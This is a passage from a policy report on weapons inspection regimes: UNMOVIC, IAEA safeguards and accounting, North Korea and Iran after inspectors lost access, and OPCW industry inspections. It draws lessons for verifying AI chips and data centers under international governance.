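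UNSCOM at first relied on donations and frozen Iraqi assets, and its chairman spent much of his time asking governments for help. From 1996 it had a more secure source of funding, 0.8 percent of the revenue from Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales. UNMOVIC inherited this income and used it to buy its own equipment and set up a screening laboratory. It reported to the Security Council every three months, whereas UNSCOM had reported every six months from 1996. A College of Commissioners, made up of outside experts, reviewed UNMOVIC's reports first. UNMOVIC also separated the people who ran inspections from those who assessed the results, although in practice both groups competed for the same few experienced inspectors.

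UNMOVIC was more independent of governments than UNSCOM, but lost some expertise as a result. Governments had sent UNSCOM some of their best specialists for free, particularly in the early years, and few countries have people who have made biological or chemical weapons. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and UNMOVIC eventually kept perhaps a third of the experienced staff.

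### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Iraq let the inspectors back in under threat of invasion, and they resumed work on 27 November 2002. In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, only a small number of empty chemical warheads. It also found that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of them under supervision. According to UNMOVIC's review, Iraq had hidden some prohibited missile projects from inspectors in 1992 and 1993, but halted them once the monitoring system was fully running. It resumed such work only between 1999 and 2002, when inspectors were absent. The IAEA found no evidence of a revived nuclear program and showed that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forged.

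The invasion began in March 2003 regardless. The inspectors had not found the alleged weapons, but they could not show that none existed. Two weeks before the war, UNMOVIC produced *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a long list of open questions, because the Council had instructed it to identify the remaining disarmament tasks. Many of the questions concerned weapons that Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991 without witnesses or proper records. Missing growth media had been a sign of a real program in 1995, but by 2003 most gaps in Iraq's accounts were there because it had poor evidence of destruction that had really happened. Inspectors could not tell from the accounts alone whether a gap meant a real program or poorly documented destruction.

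More time might have helped, but American forces were already gathering in the Gulf, and UNMOVIC was under pressure to check every lead that governments supplied. Those governments also weighed its findings against what they believed from their own intelligence. In *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, Sellström writes from his experience as an UNSCOM chief inspector that Western intelligence agencies lost their objectivity because their governments wanted to topple Saddam Hussein. He also thinks UNSCOM could never have guaranteed full disarmament, since a handful of missiles filled with VX or dried anthrax would have been a serious threat and very hard to find.

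After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a search team sent by the coalition, found no such weapons, and a US commission later called the prewar intelligence "dead wrong". Ekéus reads the group's results as proof that UNSCOM and the IAEA had finished the job by 1997, though he is judging his own work. But the Iraq Survey Group (2004) also found signs that Iraq hoped to resume biological weapons work one day, including research into making its own growth media. Still, the inspectors' results were a much better guide than the intelligence to whether Iraq had stockpiles, the question that mattered most in 2003. The US ambassador to the UN, Zalmay Khalilzad, later conceded that Washington had underestimated Iraq's weapons in 1991 and overestimated them before the 2003 war, according to The Daily Star (2007).

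### Closing down UNMOVIC

UNMOVIC continued for four years after it lost access to Iraq. The United States and the United Kingdom wanted the Council to cite the Iraq Survey Group's findings when it closed the commission. Russia questioned those findings because UNMOVIC had not seen the material behind them, and it wanted a final report from UNMOVIC. Members also disagreed about keeping a roster of experts, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10*. UNMOVIC survived the deadlock because its mandate, unlike the North Korea panel's, did not expire each year. A very small staff in New York studied satellite photographs and wrote quarterly reports. By June 2007, only two local employees remained in Iraq, according to an article reposted by Global Policy Forum.

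On 29 June 2007 the Council ended the mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA team by fourteen votes to none (United Nations 2007, *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1*). Russia abstained because the inspectors had never certified that Iraq was disarmed. The unspent oil money went to Iraq's development fund.

UNMOVIC trained inspectors for its roster until shortly before the Security Council closed it, but the Council did not decide how the UN would keep their expertise. Security Council Report's *October 2007 Monthly Forecast* (2007) still listed this as an open issue. At the time, some staff were staying on for a few months to sort the archive.

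UNMOVIC's archive was difficult to share because it contained information that could help someone build weapons, as well as the names of foreign companies, banks and individuals. The Security Council ordered strict controls on it. UNMOVIC did publish a 1,160-page history of Iraq's programs and the lessons of the inspections. Readers can learn the methods from it, but another inspectorate would still need the restricted files to trace the same suppliers. An archive on AI chip smuggling would contain similar commercial secrets, so whoever set it up would need to decide in advance who could inherit it.

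Ekéus has proposed a permanent verification body under the Security Council, with its own analysts and a regularly trained roster of inspectors. This would preserve the expertise that the UN put at risk in 2007. But the body's right to enter a country would still come from the Council, and the inspectors in Iraq lost that right in practice once the permanent members stopped agreeing.

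## How IAEA safeguards work where a state cooperates

The IAEA inspects mainly under agreements with individual states, so its inspectors can keep working when the Security Council is divided. The usual type is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, in which a state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. The state must keep accounts of the material, report them to the agency and let inspectors check them.

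The example below is an imaginary small factory that turns plutonium powder into reactor fuel, but the steps are the ones the IAEA follows at real plants.

### A year at a plutonium plant

Safeguards begin before any plutonium arrives. The state sends the IAEA information on the plant's layout and capacity, the route the material will take through it, and how the operator will measure the material. Inspectors compare the drawings with the building, and do so again during the plant's life, because someone could use an undeclared pipe or door to remove material. They are already checking a large plutonium fuel plant under construction in Japan, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency also uses the design to choose where the operator must measure material entering or leaving.

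At the agency's headquarters in Vienna, a state evaluation group works out how the state could get material for a bomb, for example by removing plutonium from this plant or by enriching uranium in secret, and how long each route would take. Routes that take two years or less count as near term. The group assigns more inspection effort to routes that are quicker or involve more sensitive material, then writes an annual plan of visits and measurements for the whole country. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied a standardized version of this method to 45 states, and almost all of them could expect no more visits than before.

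The operator records every receipt and shipment, and the national authority reports the changes to the IAEA each month. Inspectors come about once a month because the agency wants to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within that time (IAEA, 2025).

Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't stop them from doing so. Inspectors used to send many seals back to Vienna for examination, but they can now check a newer type on the spot. Image recognition software helps them review the camera footage at seven facilities in Canada. Many cameras and sensors transmit their data directly to the agency's offices. The IAEA reports that its main monitoring systems worked more than 99.9 percent of the time in the year to June 2025. In Ukraine, they helped preserve continuity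 of knowledge at sites that inspectors had trouble reaching because of the war.

Once a year the operator stops production, empties the equipment as far as possible and counts all the nuclear material. The operator then draws up a physical inventory listing, which Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes as an itemized list of the material's type, quantity, form and location.

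Measuring every item would take too long, so inspectors check a random sample. Suppose the listing shows 507 kilograms of plutonium in 250 cans of about 2 kilograms each. To steal 8 kilograms, someone could empty four cans and refill them with a harmless powder. If inspectors picked 40 cans at random, they would have about a 50 percent chance of picking at least one of those four. For a 90 percent chance, they would need to pick about 110.

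A more careful thief might take 32 grams from each can. Every can would be short by only 1.6 percent, which a quick check could miss. Inspectors therefore use portable radiation detectors on many cans to find large shortfalls, and take small samples from a few cans for precise chemical analysis, usually at the agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna.

### When the books do not balance

Inspectors next compare the count with the accounts. The European Nuclear Society's *Material unaccounted for* defines that term as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the account books. The calculation is:

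unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the plant began the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, received 200, shipped 190 and ended with 507, the result is:

500 + 200 − 190 − 507 = 3 kilograms

A small difference is normal because no measurement is exact and some powder always stays behind in pipes, filters and the sealed boxes where staff handle plutonium. The difference can even be negative, meaning the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

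Inspectors have to decide whether measurement error could explain the missing 3 kilograms. Suppose the measurement error in the whole balance has a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. If nobody had removed anything and the instruments had no consistent bias, the result would fall within 2 kilograms of zero in about 95 percent of years. It would be 3 kilograms or more from zero in only about one year in 370. Ordinary measurement error is therefore an unlikely explanation.

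However, 3 kilograms is well below what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, the approximate amount at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. Inspectors still would not ignore the loss, because losing 3 kilograms every year would add up to 9 kilograms in three years.

The inspectors would first look for simple explanations, such as arithmetic errors and unrecorded shipments, and compare the plant's figures with those of its suppliers and customers for the same consignments. They would ask the operator to recalibrate the instruments, measure some items again and search the equipment for trapped powder. They would also review the seals and camera footage, and check earlier balances for small losses that recur each year, which could come from a faulty scale or gradual theft. If the state could not explain the difference, the matter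 would go to senior officials and eventually to the Board of Governors.

A large discrepancy can have an innocent cause. By 1994, about 70 kilograms of plutonium, almost nine significant quantities, had built up inside equipment at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. The operator had to clean out the equipment to recover most of the plutonium.

The method works less well at large plants, because the uncertainty grows with the amount of material. In the example, 1 kilogram is 0.5 percent of the plutonium received during the year. At a plant that received 5 tonnes, 0.5 percent would be 25 kilograms, so the annual balance could not reveal a loss of 8 kilograms. For the large plant under construction in Japan, the IAEA therefore plans to rely heavily on instruments that measure plutonium automatically during production. The agency also helps run a laboratory that analyzes samples at Rokkasho, the site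 of Japan's large reprocessing plant.

Accounting is easier at a power reactor than at a plutonium plant, because a reactor's fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. A missing assembly can't be a measurement error. AI chips are also separate items, so an inventory of them would be more like a reactor's.

### From one plant to a whole country

The state evaluation group combines the plant's results with everything else the agency knows about the country. Krawec divides this information into three streams: what the state reports, what the agency collects through its inspections, and what comes from other sources, such as news reports, satellite images and other governments. The group checks each stream against the others. If a neighbouring country reports selling the state uranium that does not appear in the state's accounts, the group will ask about it.

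The group writes up its evaluation, and committees from across the safeguards department review it. Each year, separate teams re-examine the evaluations of a few states. The agency then draws a formal conclusion about each state for which it has enough information, and reports these conclusions to the Board in an annual report.

The strongest conclusion the IAEA can draw about a state, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, the agency must find no sign of diverted declared material or of undeclared material or activities. According to the EU, 75 states received this conclusion in the report on 2025. A more limited conclusion covers only the material that the state declared. For 2024, the IAEA drew some kind of conclusion for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. Of these, 31 states with only an ordinary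 agreement received the limited one.

The broader conclusion means that the agency looked systematically for a secret program and found no sign of one, which does not prove that none exists. It also depends on access. In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without declarations and inspections it could not rule out diversion there.

### The search for undeclared material

A comprehensive agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, but routine inspections take place at agreed points in declared facilities. This is why the agency missed so much in Iraq before 1991. Inspectors regularly checked the declared fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, but had no routine right to enter the other buildings on the site where Iraqi scientists did secret work.

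The agency has a stronger power, the special inspection, which it can request when information from the state and routine inspections is not enough for it to do its job. In 1992 the Board confirmed that special inspections could include undeclared sites. The agency must first consult the state, which has to agree to the additional access. If the state refuses, the Board can declare the access "essential and urgent", and the state must then comply without delay or be in breach of its agreement.

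The IAEA has used its special inspection power only twice. Romania invited an inspection in 1992, and North Korea refused one in 1993. A request amounts to a public statement that the agency doesn't trust what a government has told it, so officials have good reason to try everything else first.

In the mid-1990s the agency also began environmental sampling at places its inspectors could already visit. Inspectors wipe walls, floors and equipment with clean cotton cloths. Nuclear work releases particles too small to see, and some cling to surfaces for years. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle, which shows how enriched the uranium is. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium only to 5 percent, and a cloth picks up particles enriched to 60 percent, the state has to explain where they came from. The explanation may be innocent, because particles can also arrive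 on second-hand equipment. The IAEA and its partner laboratories are developing ways to date uranium particles, which would help inspectors test such explanations.

Other improvements needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the Board approved the model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign in addition to its ordinary agreement. The state must then declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make enrichment equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors also gain "complementary access" to more places, often at short notice.

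| Type of visit | Where inspectors can go | Usual notice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | Agreed points in declared facilities | 24 hours for plutonium and for uranium enriched above 5 percent, otherwise a week |
| Unannounced routine inspection | The same points | None |
| Complementary access | Other buildings on nuclear sites, and further places under the Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or two hours at a site that inspectors are already visiting |
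| Special inspection | Places beyond routine access, including undeclared sites | As soon as possible after talks with the state |

Under a two-hour notice rule, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have finished checking the declared fuel and then asked to see the building next door. Iraqi staff could have moved papers or a small machine in that time, but they would have struggled to remove an enrichment installation and every trace of uranium.

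The Additional Protocol still gives inspectors far less freedom than UNSCOM had in Iraq. The agency may not mechanically check every entry in a state's expanded declaration. It can ask to visit an undeclared place, but only to take environmental samples. If the state can't provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, for example by letting inspectors take samples nearby. To protect commercial secrets, the state may also restrict what inspectors see, as long as they can still answer their question.

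Inspectors rarely use complementary access. In 2018 they used it 183 times, out of 3,011 verification visits, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. It is probably a stronger deterrent than one would expect from so few visits, because a state with something to hide can't know which building inspectors will ask to enter.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, but without it the IAEA can't give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear material. By June 2026, 140 states had both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, according to the Japanese Permanent Mission in Vienna.

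Safeguards also have a gap in states with very little nuclear material. Many of these states have a small quantities protocol, which suspends much of the ordinary safeguards agreement. Under the original version, a state does not have to send a first report on its material, and the agency can't carry out verification there. In 2025 thirteen states, most of them unlikely places for a nuclear program, still had this version, and the IAEA says it can no longer draw any conclusion about them.

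### How the agency keeps its memory

Each annual evaluation builds on the ones before it. The IAEA keeps a state's design information, accounting reports and inspection results together, so a new inspector can look up what colleagues saw at the plant years earlier. By June 2025, 127 states were using a secure website to submit their declarations. The site also keeps a log of their exchanges with the agency, a feature the IAEA added to strengthen its institutional memory.

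The agency collects public information in the same systematic way. Krawec describes a database that gathers news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software labels each item by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and estimates its relevance. Each analyst covers certain countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding new items and correcting their labels. The North Korea panel relied on the same kind of sources but had far poorer tools.

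Many IAEA specialists stay long enough to know a country well. The agency normally limits professional staff to seven years, but it makes exceptions for people who are hard to replace. New inspectors take a six-month introductory course and do much of their later training at working nuclear plants. Only eleven people completed the introductory course in the year to June 2025, so the agency could not quickly replace a large number of inspectors if they left at once.

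The IAEA uses its own laboratory at Seibersdorf and a network of 26 qualified laboratories in the European Commission and 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. The agency regularly tests the laboratories against one another, and it can send parts of one environmental sample to several of them. A government would find it hard to dismiss a result if laboratories in rival countries agreed on it. The agency also stores leftover sample cloths from past inspections so that scientists can re-examine them when a new question arises or their methods improve.

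A permanent body can still lose knowledge when staff retire or money runs short. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) lists maintaining "critical institutional knowledge" among the main challenges for the safeguards program.

### Staff and money

According to the IAEA, its safeguards department had about 870 staff from nearly 100 countries in 2022, including about 275 inspectors who regularly worked in the field. They were responsible for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. The rest included analysts, laboratory scientists and equipment technicians.

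In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verification visits, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The agency is expanding its remote observation faster than its fieldwork. In 2023 it bought 1,768 images, by its own count, and made slightly more visits than in 2025.

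The IAEA's regular budget for nuclear verification in 2026 is €171.4 million, or 39 percent of its regular operating budget. That is roughly €130,000 for each facility or other location under safeguards. The secretariat had asked for enough to keep pace with inflation, but member states agreed only to hold the budget at its 2025 level in cash terms. The IAEA puts the resulting cut in real terms at 3.8 percent a year across the whole organization, while more countries are planning nuclear power stations.

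Replacing equipment will add to the strain. The safeguards department had spent more than €259 million on the equipment and software in use in mid-2025, and the IAEA expects to need more money for replacements from the late 2020s than members have given in the past. The agency already depends on voluntary contributions of money, equipment and training sites from some members. A government that wanted to weaken safeguards could reduce its voluntary support without winning a vote.

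### How the Board votes

The Board has 35 member governments. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, mainly countries with advanced nuclear technology, so the major nuclear powers keep their seats year after year. The General Conference, which includes all member states, elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with seats reserved for each region.

Members of the IAEA Board usually try to agree without a vote. When they can't, a simple majority usually decides, and abstentions do not count. On 20 November 2025 the Board adopted a resolution on Iran by nineteen votes to three, with twelve abstentions (IAEA, 2025). Russia and China voted against it but had no veto.

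The same simple majority is enough to find a state in breach of its safeguards agreement, but budget decisions require two-thirds of the votes. If all 35 members vote, twelve can block the budget, but it takes eighteen to block a finding of breach.

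## The IAEA without access: North Korea and Iran

When a state shuts IAEA inspectors out, the agency keeps its staff, its files and its legal claim to enter, but it can no longer say how much nuclear material the state has. North Korea has kept inspectors out since 2009. Iran has not let them into any of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025.

### The plutonium that did not match

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel just once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb.

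Inspectors tested this claim with samples from the separation plant in Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site. Plutonium-241 decays into another element, americium, at about 5 percent a year. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the ratio of americium to plutonium-241 in a sample shows when the separation took place. If North Korea's account had been true, all the samples would have dated to 1990. Instead they showed separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the plant's waste did not match the declared product either.

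The agency now knew that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Examining more of the waste would have shown how much fuel had gone through the plant. American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon where North Korea seemed to have hidden waste. North Korea called them military sites, and in February 1993 it refused the agency's request for a special inspection.

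*UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Mutalov, 2025) describes how the Board gave North Korea one more chance and avoided the word "non-compliance" in its resolution, because that finding would have obliged it to report the case to the Security Council. North Korea still announced in March that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Council. The Council only called on North Korea to reconsider, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

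The special inspection never took place. Under a 1994 agreement between North Korea and the United States, inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years to monitor a freeze at five facilities. They could verify the freeze but not what North Korea had produced before 1992. Mutalov notes that inspectors under this arrangement also did not detect a uranium enrichment program that began in the late 1990s.

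North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and let them back in July 2007 to monitor plants it had shut down. In April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea told them to remove their seals and switch off their cameras. They left within days and have not returned.

### Watching North Korea from above

The agency now follows North Korea's program mainly through commercial satellite images and published material. It matches its wording to the strength of the evidence, as these examples from its *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) show.

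| What the agency observed | How it worded the finding |
|---|---|
| Cooling water flowing from the older reactor at Yongbyon | "indications of the operation" of the reactor |
| Strong water flow, steam and melting river ice at a new reactor | Signs that it "had reached criticality", meaning a self-sustaining nuclear reaction |
| A steam plant running beside the plutonium separation plant | "consistent with waste treatment or maintenance activity" |
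| New buildings at the fuel plant | "may be related to conversion and fuel fabrication" |

The IAEA adds a general warning that without access it can't confirm whether any of these facilities is operating, or for what purpose.

Reactors are the easiest to monitor because they release a lot of heat. An enrichment plant releases much less and can look like an ordinary factory. For years the agency could say only that a complex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, shared features with the known enrichment plant at Yongbyon. In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of a hall full of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. By June 2025 IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi was calling Kangson an enrichment plant.

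The agency became more confident about another building at Yongbyon in much the same way. Satellite images showed construction starting in December 2024, according to Beyond Parallel, a research project at a Washington think tank. In June 2025 Grossi said only that the building's dimensions and features were similar to Kangson's. A year later state media published photographs of a new enrichment plant. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* quotes Grossi as saying the interior they showed was "consistent with" what the agency had observed of the building. In a report dated 28 August 2026, the agency identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant, with room for up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges), according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*.

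The agency could identify the plant partly because North Korea wanted to show it off and published pictures of the inside, which a state trying to hide an enrichment plant would not do.

Private analysts study the same sort of images, but the agency can also draw on its inspectors' years at Yongbyon, for example by comparing a reactor shutdown with earlier operating cycles. Neither the agency nor the analysts can measure how much uranium or plutonium North Korea produces. In April 2026 Grossi spoke of a "very serious increase" in North Korea's ability to make weapons and of an arsenal estimated at a few dozen warheads, according to Daily Sabah's *North Korea expanding ability to build nuclear weapons*. Similarly, satellite images of cooling equipment can show that an AI data center is running but not what it is computing.

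### Iran after the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but had to cancel because Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

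In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted a new resolution against Iran. It still admitted inspectors to undamaged sites during the winter. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that they had visited twelve of the thirteen by 27 February 2026. The thirteenth was a power station in early construction, with no nuclear material.

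The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a new war, and the agency stopped its inspections. Since then inspectors have reached only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

| Period | Nuclear facilities that inspectors reached |
|---|---|
| Late August to November 2025 | Bushehr and four facilities in Tehran |
| Late November 2025 to February 2026 | The other undamaged facilities, except the unfinished power station |
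| March to early June 2026 | Bushehr, on 1–3 June |
| June to early September 2026 | None |
| September to November 2026 | Bushehr, on 12–15 September |

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, to be followed by 60 days of talks. Grossi said inspections would go ahead soon, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to open the bombed sites before a final agreement and practical steps to lift US sanctions, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By early September the two sides were exchanging strikes again. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in one week and Iran hit American targets in Jordan.

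The Board still had not reported its June 2025 finding to the Security Council, although the IAEA Statute requires it to. It had put this off at five meetings to give Iran time to cooperate, according to a joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). On 9 September 2026 it voted to refer Iran to the Council, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against the referral, which was Iran's first in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

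No country could veto the referral, but the Board took fifteen months to make it. The Security Council met on 27 October, and Grossi again asked Iran for access. The referral was largely symbolic because China and Russia could veto any new sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In September the two countries had again rejected the legitimacy of the Council's Iran sanctions committee, which kept the committee from working, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026).

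At the Board's November meeting, Grossi reported that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

### Why a return would not close the gap

Inspectors last saw Iran's most highly enriched uranium on 10 June 2025, according to Firstpost. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) puts the stock at 440.9 kilograms when the bombing began three days later, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kilograms. The uranium was enriched to as much as 60 percent. Weapons typically need about 90 percent, and with further enrichment the stock would be enough for ten weapons. Iran also had about 9,400 kilograms of less enriched uranium.

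By November 2026 the IAEA had missed its monthly checks on the highly enriched uranium for 17 months, and Iran had not told it what remained. Murphy reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms are still at one site. In February 2026 the agency's satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

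If inspectors returned tomorrow and found 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, the missing 141 kilograms would be enough for about three weapons. Bombs might have scattered it or buried it under rubble, or Iran might have moved it or enriched it further at a hidden plant. Inspectors could test debris for traces of uranium, but they could not weigh what had spread through a collapsed tunnel. If most of the stock was gone, an error of only 10 percent in estimating the bombing losses could let nearly a weapon's worth go unnoticed. The same percentage error would matter less if the losses were small.

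If inspectors found the whole stock in its original containers with the seals intact, they could answer most of the questions about that material, but they could not rule out new production from the less enriched uranium. They have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so they don't know how many centrifuges Iran has made or where they all are.

The agency had warned that year that it was losing continuity of knowledge. According to Crisis Group, Grossi told the Board that his confidence in maintaining it "had been declining over time" because Iran had not given inspectors access to their monitoring equipment.

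To establish a new baseline, the agency first wants Iran to submit updated design information for the damaged plants and a special report on all its enriched uranium. The two sides would then have to agree on how inspectors could enter those plants. Inspectors would compare the buildings with the designs and measure the uranium they found, including any in the Isfahan tunnels. They would also have to locate the new Isfahan enrichment plant, which Iran says was attacked. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Iran could have reported the plant much earlier, but in 2021 it stopped applying a rule that requires states to report new facilities as soon as they decide to build them.

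To verify the rest of the country, the agency would also need a reliable count of Iran's centrifuges and the wider access in the Additional Protocol, which Iran stopped applying in 2021. Once inspectors had a verified inventory, they could seal it and start a new record from that date. They would still have to reconstruct the missing period from Iranian documents, satellite images and physical traces.

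AI chips would pose a similar problem after a gap in monitoring. Serial numbers could show that the same chips were back in their racks, but not which models someone had trained on them in the meantime.

### Iran's reasons for refusing

Iran says the attacks created the problem. In February 2026 it told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while the threats continued, and that inspections would conflict with its essential security. In November it refused even to discuss resuming inspections while the US president was publicly threatening further attacks, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

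Iran also accuses the agency of helping the attackers. In June 2025 Araghchi blamed Grossi's reporting for the Board's finding of non-compliance and for the bombing that followed. Israel attacked one day after the Board's vote. It must have been preparing for much longer, so the vote can't have prompted the operation, but it may have made the attack easier to justify.

Iran's more practical worry is that inspection data could help an attacker choose targets. In its November 2026 letter, it objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and asked the agency to ensure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" such information. Attackers did not need the IAEA to find the large, well-known plants at Natanz and Fordow. But the special report the agency wants would give the location of the surviving uranium, which would be very useful to anyone planning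 another strike.

The agency's rules forbid its staff to reveal such secrets, but its reports on Iran go to member states, including the United States. Reuters and the Associated Press saw the confidential November report on the day the agency circulated it. Governments would have similar fears about declaring their most important data centers, so an AI inspectorate would need to keep exact locations and layouts out of its reports to members.

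Grossi replied in February that Iran could not make its cooperation depend on the removal of "perceived threats". He has said Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but he has offered to take its security concerns into account when deciding how inspections would work. Iran has also accused the agency of failing to condemn the strikes. On the first day of the bombing, Grossi told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and cited earlier resolutions that treat such attacks as violations of international law.

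The Western governments add, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that no technical or nuclear safety problem is keeping inspectors out. This statement does not address Iran's fear of another attack. But Iran opened undamaged sites after the first round of bombing, so the danger did not make all inspections impossible.

### Returning after a long absence

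The agency still has a team preparing for a return to North Korea, supported in part by voluntary contributions from member states. Inspectors could go back promptly after a political agreement if North Korea asked them to and the Board approved. They would have existing files to work from, although many of the plants have changed since 2009 and some are new.

Syria shows how useful such files can be. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the eastern province of Deir el-Zour, and Syria later levelled the site. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" an undeclared nuclear reactor, but the Syrian government would not cooperate enough to settle the matter. After Bashar al-Assad fell, a new government admitted inspectors to the suspected sites. In September 2026 the agency said it was "able to establish" that the old government had concealed nuclear material and facilities,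 including an unfinished reactor and a fuel plant, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The agency kept the Syrian case open for fifteen years but could not settle it until the government that hid the reactor was gone. Iran would be harder, because inspectors would have to establish what the damaged buildings had been for and also trace uranium that may have been moved or used.

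## How the OPCW inspects chemical plants

The IAEA mostly inspects places built to handle nuclear material. OPCW inspectors also visit ordinary companies that make plastics, pesticides, inks and medicines, because their equipment and some of their ingredients can be used to make chemical weapons. That makes the OPCW the closest precedent for inspecting private companies that run AI data centers. By the end of August 2025, it had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

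### Which plants a state must declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. For inspections, it also sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but companies don't make them in large commercial quantities. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and dyes but is also a raw material for mustard gas. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, have large civilian markets. Phosgene was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

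A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons. The main thresholds in the *Chemical Weapons Convention* are annual amounts, and the treaty sets a lower declaration threshold for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons.

| Type of plant | State must declare it above | Routine inspections possible above |
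|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams for research or medicine; any amount for protective work, such as testing gas masks | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times those amounts |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other plants | 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes in either case |

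An ink maker that used 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year would appear in its country's declaration but would not face routine inspections unless its use rose to, say, 15 tonnes. The company reports to its own government, which sends the OPCW a declaration each year. Governments need national laws to make companies cooperate. Britain passed its law in 1996, according to the energy department's guidance for companies (DESNZ 2016).

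Thresholds spare small firms a lot of paperwork, but they can also let small weapons programs escape inspection. In *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, Trapp and Tang (2021), who both worked at the OPCW in its early years, urge its members to review the industry rules, partly because future programs might have smaller footprints or buy ingredients through illegal networks. A threshold for AI data centers would have the same weakness.

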